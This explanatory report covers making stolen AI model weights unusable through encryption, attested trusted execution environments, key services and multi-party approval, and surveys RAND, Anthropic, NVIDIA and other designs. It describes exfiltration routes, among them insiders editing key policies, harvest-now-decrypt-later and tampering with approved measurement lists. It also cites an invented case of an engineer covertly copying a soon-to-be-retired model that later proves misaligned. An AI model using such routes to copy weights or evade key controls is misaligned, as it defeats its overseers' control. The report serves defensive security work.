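# Making stolen or copied AI model weights unusable with encryption and attested hardware

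## Why is a copied model dangerous, and what would make the copy useless?

A trained AI model is a set of files made up almost entirely of numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a network and adjusts the weights until the network performs well. The weights then determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable computers can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

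One proposed remedy is to make the weights unusable even if someone copies them. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, and a separate system releases the decryption key only to hardware that can prove which software it is running. In stricter versions, several people or institutions must also agree first. A thief who took the files would have a terabyte or two of unreadable data. Most of the parts already exist, some in ordinary cryptography and some in *confidential computing*, which means processing data inside shielded hardware to protect it while in use.

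### The files, and the rules around them

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish file sizes, but in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put a model of this scale online for anyone to download. Its documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a compact format that uses about four bits per weight. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on a single two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

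RAND, an American policy research organization, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the large size of weight files makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. For example, a network alarm can catch a terabyte leaving a data center overnight. File size helps much less against a person whose job is to move such files.

According to the same study, the weights matter more than the other things a developer might lose because whoever copies them avoids the cost of training, research and data collection. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An attacker would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). They would also need the architecture, or layout of the network, which they might be able to infer from the structure of the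 weights. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. These were a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Most controls on how a model is used are separate from its weights. Suppose a developer's board approves a model for use by hospitals, on condition that the server logs every request and a filter blocks certain answers. The log and the filter are separate programs, so someone who copies the weights to another server can run the same model without them. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests. That training is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the files can remove it with further training. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, observes that once weights leave the builder's data center, the builder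 has no technical means of enforcing a contract.

### Who might hold an unauthorized copy

The familiar case is an outside thief, who might be a lone hacker, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. The thief starts with no permissions and usually wants whatever is easiest to steal, such as a file in cloud storage or a neglected backup.

The host operator, which is whoever runs the server, its system software and its building, already has the model's files on its disks and does not need to break in. This happens because developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and some customers now insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for the worst case. They assume that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the shielded hardware, and that the model's owner, the host and the customer each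 regard the other two as possible attackers.

An administrator works for the organization that owns the model and can manage its storage, accounts or keys. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an insider who bypasses the interface for user requests and downloads the weights directly from the company's model registry. Encryption alone may not prevent this. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, someone takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the access policy to permit decryption. A malicious administrator could do the same without taking over an account. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts the theft of weights among the main harms that can come from models a developer uses internally.

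The hardest person to guard against is a leader of the owning organization who wants an unrecorded deployment, a second copy running where the board, the regulator or the safety staff cannot see it. A chief executive or a minister has lawful authority over the model and the people who protect it, so they can simply order the copy. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) offers an invented case in which Marcus, a co-founder and the lead security engineer of an AI company, has grown attached to a model that the company is about to retire. He asks a colleague to copy it to approved company infrastructure. The colleague knows that Marcus is extremely careful and sees little to worry about. Months later the company finds that the model is badly misaligned and withdraws it. Marcus's motive is unusual, but any senior person could make the same request for any reason, and nothing in it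 would trigger an alarm. Only a control that the leader cannot waive alone would stop it, which is why the release of a key should require approval from several parties.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights are *at rest* when stored on a disk, *in transit* when crossing a network, and *in use* when a processor is computing with them. Protection for the first two is routine. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) notes that companies have for years encrypted customers' data on disk and on the network, but that the data is in memory as plain text once a model starts to process it. The same is true of the weights.

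Disk encryption is a form of *symmetric encryption*, in which the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles the data. The usual cipher, AES, has keys of at most 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Encryption therefore leaves only a 32-byte key to guard instead of 1.56 terabytes of data, and the scrambled files can sit in ordinary storage. This works well against someone who steals a drive. It does little on a running machine, because the operating system holds the key and decrypts the files for any program with permission to read them, and whoever administers the system decides which programs have permission.

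Keeping the weights encrypted during the computation would solve this, but with ordinary encryption the processor needs the decrypted numbers to get the right results. A model multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. If an input is 6 and a weight is 0.5, the product is 3. If encryption has turned the 0.5 into, say, 212, the product is 1,272, and no later step turns that back into 3. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that large models require.

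The weights must be unencrypted somewhere whenever the model is running, and a commercial model runs around the clock. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a window of vulnerability that only shielded hardware can close. The paper's agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists in industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities.

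### How a machine proves what it is running

The shielded hardware is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a computer whose memory the hardware hides from the machine's own operating system and administrators. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that in common designs, a small engine in the processor encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The processor still computes on unencrypted data, but an administrator who inspects the memory from outside sees only encrypted data. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that an engineer could otherwise use to pause a program and look inside. Large models do most of their arithmetic on separate AI chips, so those chips need protection too, and some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode.

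Before sending the key to a program on a distant machine, possibly someone else's, the owner of the weights needs to know that it is the right program. A TEE alone does not establish this, because the host operator could start one with a program that accepts the key, decrypts the weights and writes them to a disk.

A cryptographic *hash function* computes a short fingerprint from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint. A *measurement* is a fingerprint that the hardware computes from the software loaded into a TEE.

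The other tool is the *public-key signature*. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the message since. A TEE's hardware contains a private key called the attestation key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. In *attestation*, the hardware uses its key to sign a report of the measurement, and a remote party checks the signed report.

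A *key service* holds the decryption key and decides whether to release it, based on an attestation and a policy. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives a small example. It was written in September 2026 by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, the company behind the format it demonstrates. In the example, the policy lists the measurement of an approved program for running the model. When a request includes that measurement, the key service releases the key. When a second request includes a different measurement, representing a modified version of the program, the key service refuses because that measurement is not on the accepted list. A host operator who added a few lines to save the weights to disk would also change the program's measurement and would not get the key.

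Siddique's example is a simulation that illustrates the decision rule. It used software-generated attestations and a placeholder key, with no model weights or shielded hardware, so it doesn't show whether real hardware can keep the secret. Even with real hardware, the rule is only as reliable as the approved list and the signature. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't establish that it is safe, so if reviewers approve a program that can export the weights, it can still export them. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the attestation key is still inside the chip. Pogorelec points out that an attacker who has extracted the key can sign with it too. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on such chips.

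### What "inert" means

An *inert copy* is a copy of encrypted weights that its holder cannot run because they cannot get the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format for models. Under its standard, even an attacker who has the complete file and can copy and analyze it with any available tool should find it computationally infeasible to recover meaningful content or use the model in any way. The paper assumes a trustworthy key service and does not cover how to protect that service, which is much of the difficulty.

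A copied model can be useless to a thief but fully usable by an administrator who can edit the key service's policy. Even a useless copy stays that way only while two conditions hold.

The key must stay out of attackers' reach for as long as the model is worth having. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who "harvest now, decrypt later" by storing the encrypted files and waiting for a breach of the key service, a flaw in the cipher or a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Changing the key after a theft protects only newly encrypted files, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

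There must also be no plaintext (unencrypted) copy. Training normally leaves unencrypted weights on the developer's servers, and engineers save snapshots and make backups. A thief who finds one forgotten snapshot or backup has the model without needing a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise developers to destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as they have encrypted them. For the most dangerous models, they suggest training inside a TEE, so that not even the owner has direct access to the weights. Training inside a TEE matters most for the leader who wants an unrecorded deployment, because encryption does not constrain someone who can order a copy before it starts.

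The definition covers only files. Someone with permission to use the model can still misuse it, and a rival can train an imitation on its answers. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms of training such imitations.

### Deletion, watermarks and off switches

Deletion, an older remedy, works only on copies that somebody can find. A developer can wipe its own servers and demand that a host operator do the same, but it can't check that the host kept no copy, and it can't wipe a thief's drive. Encrypting the weights before they are copied also protects against copies that nobody knows about.

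A watermark is a hidden mark of origin. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protections for models on devices such as drones and medical sensors, describes two ways to make one. The developer can embed ownership information in the weights or train the model to respond in a distinctive way to secret inputs. If each copy has a different mark, an investigator can also work out which one leaked. But the survey notes that watermarks don't prevent a thief from using the model in private. They would also do little about an unrecorded deployment, since an investigator needs the copy, or at least its answers, to check for the mark.

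A remote off switch sends running software a command to stop. It works only if the software receives and executes the command, so a person who holds unencrypted weights can defeat it by running them with other software or unplugging the network cable. Oesch and colleagues make the same point about revoking a device's permissions, which can cut off future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that an attacker has already extracted. A model with an off switch also keeps running if nobody acts, while an encrypted copy cannot run until somebody releases the key.

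But once a machine has the key, the owner faces the off-switch problem again. The format Siddique describes handles this with a permission that expires unless the key service renews it, in effect a lease. When the lease lapses, the program must stop serving the model and wipe the key from its memory. This works only if the program inside the TEE does both, and the evidence that it will is its measurement and the code review someone did before approving it.

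## Who has proposed this, and what has been built?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called in May 2024 for encrypting model weights so that only attested hardware could decrypt them. The first AI chips with confidential computing were just reaching the market. Since then, several groups have published designs, and companies have begun selling the components. The leading laboratories have said much less about whether their own best models are protected this way.

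### The proposals

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) listed six security measures, starting with "trusted computing" for AI chips. A chip would be able to prove that it was genuine and unaltered, and weights would stay encrypted until a server loaded them onto the chip. A developer could also encrypt the weights for particular chips, so that any copy could be decrypted only on hardware belonging to authorized parties. OpenAI presented this as a goal for research and investment. It called the technology nascent, noted that the equivalent on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that success was "far from given".

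The same year, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. It called for confidential computing at SL4, and also at SL5 because each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Target attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system |
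| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites; several people approve each full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | Confidential computing "when available"; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation or tamper-proof devices that hold the weights; no way to recover a lost key |

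Confidential computing can serve many purposes, so RAND set three conditions for using it to protect weights:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attack. The versions for AI chips available in 2024 did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE must run only code that people have specified in advance, audited and signed. That code may decrypt the weights, run the model and output its response, but it must have no way to output the weights or the key.

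RAND based its levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step. In mid-2024, RAND judged confidential computing "not production-ready" and SL5 as a whole unachievable.

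In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic produced a reference design that shows how an encrypted model can get its key and start running. They read RAND's condition about the key as effectively requiring a key service that runs inside the TEE, although the cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient place for a key. A key service inside the TEE is hard to build on some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage for a key.

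These endorsements are less independent than they look. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote the RAND report. Several people from the company also co-wrote the 2026 agenda, in which specialists ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. Gekker and colleagues disclose in the agenda that several of its recommendations match services Irregular sells, and that RAND had the paper independently reviewed for this reason. The wide agreement among RAND's interviewees is better evidence than the number of papers.

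*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most demanding version so far. It is a preliminary draft from March by a nonprofit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Laboratories would keep their most capable models in "weight enclaves", which are networks that have no outside connection and run only tested, signed programs. The AI chips would control access to their own memory, encrypt traffic between chips and resist tampering.

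According to the draft, current commercial chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and vendors don't design against physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from leaking data by chaining approved operations that are each harmless. New hardware features take years to develop, so the task force urges laboratories to press chip makers now. It lists the timely arrival of suitable chips as an open question.

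### Hiding the user's data and hiding the weights

The same hardware can protect either what users send to a model or the model itself. Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to an AI service. In a system built to hide data, the hospital's software checks the server's attestation and encrypts the notes so that only the attested program can read them. The company running the service can't read the notes, but it may well have an unencrypted copy of the weights on its disks. In a system built to hide weights, a key service acting for the model's owner checks the attestation before releasing the decryption key. The host operator can't read the weights, but the program might still log the patient notes.

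Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting model weights as independent goals. One system can do both, but the data and the weights travel by different routes and need separate designs.

The best-known attested-hardware systems in use are built to hide data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services in production that keep users' requests hidden from the company hosting them. These services are good evidence that attested hardware can support consumer products, but not that anyone has locked the weights, since a company could run such a service with a model that is free to download.

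The essay also argues that a private cloud can protect both model weights and users' requests. If the weights are decrypted only inside the boundary that protects the requests, a thief has to break the same protections to get either. The author thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building such systems and estimates a chance of about 70% that both will launch one by mid-2027. The main purpose of these services would be privacy.

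### What companies sell

The commercial case for hiding weights comes from customers who insist on keeping their data on their own machines. They can download an open model, but the owner of a secret model has had good reason not to hand over its files. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has published a reference architecture for this situation. The model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service checks the attestation before the program can read the weights. The customer controls the inputs, where the answers go and what the system logs. The documentation describes an implementation with components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix.

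NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which accompanies the architecture, makes it possible to compare the design with RAND's conditions:

- It excludes physical attack from the threats it covers.
- It puts the key with an outside authority that sends it to the TEE, so the key doesn't originate and stay inside.
- It comes closer on code. The parties agree on signed software and measured builds, although a full review of the source code is something that high-assurance customers "may still call for".

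The design therefore meets at most one of the three conditions. It also does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key-release service. It should keep the weights from a customer's ordinary system administrators, which is the commercial problem NVIDIA set out to solve, but RAND wrote its conditions with foreign intelligence services in mind.

Other companies offer similar arrangements. Fortanix's *How model owners can deploy closed weight models without fearing IP theft* advertises a product that combines TEEs, attestation and a key manager that follows the owner's policy. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the model provider's key moves to the TEE only after the two sides have verified each other.

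The hardware has also improved since the 2025 reference design, which didn't cover the connections between AI chips. The largest models need these connections because they don't fit on one chip. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 1.4 terabytes of weights, which would fill at least 18 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and data passes between the chips for every word the model produces. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors announced in January 2026, encrypts all of these connections, according to VentureBeat. A developer can now buy most of the parts for a locked model of frontier size, but their availability doesn't show which models run on them.

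### What the laboratories say about their own models

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require approval from more than one person for access to model weights and to replace standing high-level access with temporary permissions. An employee would need a hardware security device, a written justification and a colleague's approval. These controls would make it harder for one employee to copy the weights, but they wouldn't make a copy unusable.

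Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new version as requiring protection against insiders and recommending that the whole industry adopt RAND's SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. A recommendation to the industry binds Anthropic less than a promise about its own servers would. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, reports the company's view that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

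In its latest update, from October 19, 2026, Anthropic says it has built prototypes of its main workflows under "extreme security practices" to find out how much these would reduce productivity. It did not give the same attention to physical security. It plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which would make the weights hard to remove but would not by itself make a stolen copy unusable.

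The public evidence about OpenAI is more indirect. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarizes the company's 2024 account of its research systems, which included key management services, time-limited access for researchers and a requirement that several people approve infrastructure changes. In an undated job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, OpenAI seeks someone to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". The advertisement suggests that OpenAI still intends to build what it called for in 2024, but it isn't evidence that the company has run a model on such hardware.

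These statements neither confirm nor rule out that a frontier model runs in production with its weights encrypted under a key that only attested hardware can obtain. Anthropic removes details from its public security roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and other laboratories have the same reason to withhold details.

### How many designs require a quorum?

Very few proposals require a group of people to approve the release of a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, NVIDIA, and Red Hat all describe procedures that depend on attestation, with no group vote. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until it is needed. Someone might then have to connect it by hand, but one person could do that.

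OpenAI's 2024 post mentions splitting a key among several people only to contrast that approach with protecting weights. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their most important keys offline and divide them, so that several people are needed to use one. OpenAI argued that weights are different because they have to be online to be useful. This is a real difficulty, but mainly when starting a server. Once a machine has loaded the model, it can answer requests without needing the key again, so requiring several people to release the key would slow down restarting or adding servers more than everyday use.

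RAND requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each full copy of the weights from SL3 upward. It also limits the ability to make copies to 20 people. But these rules don't cover the release of a key. RAND also requires the key to stay inside the TEE, which complicates a quorum because outsiders can't hold pieces of the key. They could still vote on whether the TEE may use it.

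Of the six designs from OpenAI, RAND, Pattern Labs with Anthropic, the SL5 task force, NVIDIA, and Red Hat, only the SL5 draft extends joint approval to the keys. It calls for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving the most capable models or the keys that protect them. Laboratories could enforce this by splitting the key or using an approval system. Each laboratory would decide which operations count as sensitive, and both approvers could be its own employees. This would stop an administrator from acting alone, but a chief executive might still be able to get an unrecorded copy by ordering two employees to approve it.

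## How does an encrypted model get its key and start running?

The designs from NVIDIA, from Red Hat, and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic use different components but follow much the same sequence. The model's owner encrypts the weights once, in advance. Each server must then prove what it is running before it gets the key. The host operator, who may be hostile, relays every message between the server and the key service.

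### Encrypting the weights

The owner generates a random 32-byte *data key* and uses it to encrypt the weights and the files that describe the model's architecture. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, the *wrapping key*. The owner stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and deletes the unwrapped one.

Because a second key wraps the data key, the key service handles only 32 bytes per model. A terabyte of weights never has to pass through the service, and the wrapping key never has to leave it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that with a well-built service, decryption depends on having permission to use the key rather than on knowing it. The owner can also unwrap the data key and wrap it with a new wrapping key without encrypting the model again, but this doesn't protect the model if a thief already has the data key.

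The encrypted files can be stored almost anywhere. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the owner can put them inside the server's software image, on attached storage, or in a download service that the server contacts after it starts.

### From starting the server to releasing the key

The model runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete virtual computer with its own operating system, whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The steps below combine the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the checks in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

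1. The host operator starts the virtual machine from an approved image, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
2. A program in the virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key stays in shielded memory.
3. The key service sends a *nonce*, a random number that it will never use again.
4. The processor signs an attestation containing the measurement, the nonce and the fresh public key. The AI chips sign attestations of their own.
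5. The program sends the attestations and the wrapped data key to the key service.
6. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its policy.
7. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
8. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the AI chips.

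Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. A host operator who copies the key service's reply therefore can't read it. Substituting a different public key in the request also fails, because the processor's signature covers the original one. Reusing an old attestation fails because it contains the wrong nonce.

The measurement covers more than the program that runs the model. In NVIDIA's architecture, it also changes when the operating system's kernel, a driver or a relevant setting changes. Even a routine security update therefore cuts a server off from the key until someone approves the new measurement. The policy must also reject a virtual machine in debug mode, because that mode would let the operator observe the program as it runs.

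The key service may consist of several systems. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for software containers in which a key broker receives the request and forwards the attestations to a separate attestation service. That service compares them with known-good measurements from a third system, and may pass the AI chips' attestations to NVIDIA's online verifier. If the attestations pass, the broker issues a token, which the virtual machine exchanges for the key. Splitting the service this way lets an owner keep an existing key manager, but it adds places where control can fail. Someone who can edit the list of known-good measurements can have the key released to a program of their choice without breaking any cryptography.

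### Extending the protection to the GPU

The AI chips in these systems are graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit outside the memory that the main processor protects. The weights reach them over PCIe, a standard connection inside the server that a hostile host can tap. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs (which includes the H100) and extended it in the Blackwell generation (which includes the B200).

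In NVIDIA's current design, the virtual machine on the main processor decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. A break in either the processor's protection or the GPU's can therefore expose the model. In principle, a GPU could instead receive the encrypted weights and obtain the key itself, so that the main processor only passed along data it couldn't read.

NVIDIA has published little about how this mode works internally. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They modified the open-source drivers to record what passed through them, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their experiments used an H100.

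NVIDIA burns a unique secret identity key into each chip during manufacturing. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA, using its own copy of the root certificate in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It also checks NVIDIA's online service for revoked certificates. The GPU's signed report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. In the setup that Gu and colleagues examined, the verifier ran inside the confidential virtual machine, so the key service must either confirm that the virtual machine contains an honest verifier or check the GPU's report itself.

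The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer that the host can read. The virtual machine encrypts data before putting it there, and the GPU copies the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

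Gu and colleagues could observe this process for several kinds of traffic, but they had to infer how model weights are protected because the software that moves them is closed source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a later experiment. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB (about 8.9 GB) from a B200 back to the virtual machine and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, which together processed 8.44 GiB. The bulk data was therefore encrypted on the way. Gu and colleagues did find some plaintext in the staging buffer, but it contained details about commands, such as their order and whether they had finished, rather than weights. These details can reveal something about the computation.

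Protection varies along the route:

| Location | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's own memory | Plaintext, with access controls | Sources conflict; safest to assume plaintext, with access controls |
| Links between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |

Only access controls protect the weights inside an H100. An administrator on the host can normally read a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. Confidential mode blocks access to the protected memory and hides most of the registers. When Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register area, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do. The GPU can also wipe its memory and delete its session keys during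 a reset, before the host can see the memory again.

According to Gu and colleagues, code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. Vendors' summaries don't clearly distinguish encryption from access control. NVIDIA's article on AI factories describes workloads on Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted". Asad and Grunseid also write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, although they measured performance and took the security as given.

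Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 added memory encryption, but the paper did not test it because no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations keep weights in memory as plaintext because encrypting every memory access would be too slow. Gu and colleagues discuss two Blackwell improvements, encrypted links between GPUs and a more direct route to the virtual machine's memory, but do not mention memory encryption. An owner planning for a physical attacker should assume that anyone who can get at the memory can read the weights, although getting at it would be difficult because it is in the same package as the GPU.

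On Hopper, NVIDIA's confidential mode for several GPUs leaves the traffic between them in plaintext for speed. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA presentation for this, and *Confidential LLM Inference* agrees about the H100, although *CloakLM* describes the links as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. While a model is answering requests, most of this traffic consists of intermediate results, but copying weights from one GPU to another would expose the weights too. Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on Blackwell GPUs with encryption between them switched on.

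### Loading a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes, and a server has eight B200 GPUs. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so together they can hold 1,464 gigabytes.

The owner would probably encrypt the file with AES-GCM, a common way to use the AES cipher that also detects tampering. Each message needs a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM generates a stream of masking data from the key, the nonce and a 32-bit counter that increases with every 16-byte block. The counter limits each message to about 4.3 billion blocks, or 64 GiB (68.7 gigabytes). If the counter restarted, the mask would repeat, and an attacker could combine two blocks with the same mask to cancel it out.

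Dividing 1,000 by 68.7 gives 14.6, so the owner has to split the file into at least 15 pieces, each with its own nonce. Few ordinary files are large enough to reach this limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed a cipher's limits, especially when an owner encrypts several models with the same key. Thousands of smaller pieces would work better, because the program can't confirm that a piece is intact until it reaches the end of that piece, and because smaller pieces let it divide the work among processor cores.

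Each GPU receives an eighth of the model, or 125 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to one B200, which would load the model in 12.5 seconds if all eight links ran at full speed together. Only about one processor core at a time handles encryption for each GPU. Adding threads didn't help, and using 16 cut the speed to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 3.5 gigabytes per second, which would increase the loading time to about 36 seconds. Without confidential mode, the link ran at 51.6 gigabytes per second, enough to load the model in 2.4 seconds.

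Storage could easily be slower than the GPU links. It would have to supply 80 gigabytes per second to keep all eight links busy, but a 100-gigabit network connection carries at most 12.5 gigabytes per second and would need 80 seconds for the whole file. The virtual machine must also remove the owner's encryption before it encrypts the weights for the GPUs. At 13.9 gigabytes per second, which Asad and Grunseid give as the limit for one core, decryption would take 72 seconds on one core or nine seconds on eight. Much of this work can overlap. Starting the virtual machine and checking the attestations would add time that the paper did not measure.

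Once the weights are in GPU memory, they can stay there until the server shuts down, so this overhead occurs only when the server loads the model.

### Checking the program that gets the key

A measurement shows which program is running, not whether it is safe. The program that decrypts and loads the weights, called the *loader* here, must have access to the plaintext, so somebody has to read its code to check whether it could also send the plaintext elsewhere.

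Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models. It would seldom need to change, so reviewers wouldn't have to start again with every model release. The loader must not contain secrets of its own, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone can take it apart. All the parties should be able to read its source code.

But a server runs machine code compiled from the source, and whoever compiles it could add something after the review. A *reproducible build* addresses this by always producing exactly the same file from the same source code. The owner, the host operator and an outside reviewer can each build the loader themselves, compare the results, and check that the measurement on the approved list belongs to the code they read. Ordinary builds of the same code often differ for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp in the finished file. For a TEE,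 every stage has to be reproducible, including combining the program with its libraries and packaging the final image.

If a build isn't reproducible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or rely on a third party to build and vouch for it, but both give weaker assurance. Even reproducible builds can mislead reviewers, because people who use the same corrupted compiler will get identical, corrupted programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about build tools for an earlier type of TEE. The tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions.

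Outsiders can't currently audit all the source code used with NVIDIA's GPUs, because some of NVIDIA's software inside the virtual machine is closed source, including the part that moves weights to the GPU. Reviewers can still confirm that they all have the same copy of that software. The virtual machine may also contain a Linux kernel and large machine-learning libraries, and a bug in any of them could let an attacker take over a program that has already passed attestation. NVIDIA lists vulnerable code inside the virtual machine among the threats that its architecture does not cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start with an empty image and add only what the loader needs.

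NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the model provider shipping the virtual machine as an encrypted image. This protects the provider's code but makes independent review harder. If the aim is to keep a host operator from stealing the weights, the provider can review its own loader. Internal review isn't enough against a chief executive who wants an unrecorded deployment and can tell the company's engineers what to approve. Someone outside the executive's control would have to read the code, reproduce the build and have a say in what goes on the approved list.

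### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the key service. The easiest is with the cloud company that hosts the model. Some cloud key services can already check attestations, so the owner has little to build. But the cloud company has physical and network access to the key service and might be able to bypass its policy, so this choice largely fails if the purpose is to keep the weights from that company. An attacker who takes over the owner's cloud account can also change the policy.

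If the owner runs the service on its own machine, the cloud company no longer holds the key. The owner then has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the key and write software that validates attestations correctly. A mistake in the validation could let a malicious program pass as an approved one. The owner's administrators could still misuse the service, so this setup protects better against a dishonest host than against an insider.

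In NVIDIA's key-release flow, the model provider uploads its keys to an on-premises key manager. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model's owner controls a key manager protected only by software policies, that party has the technical ability to decrypt the weights.

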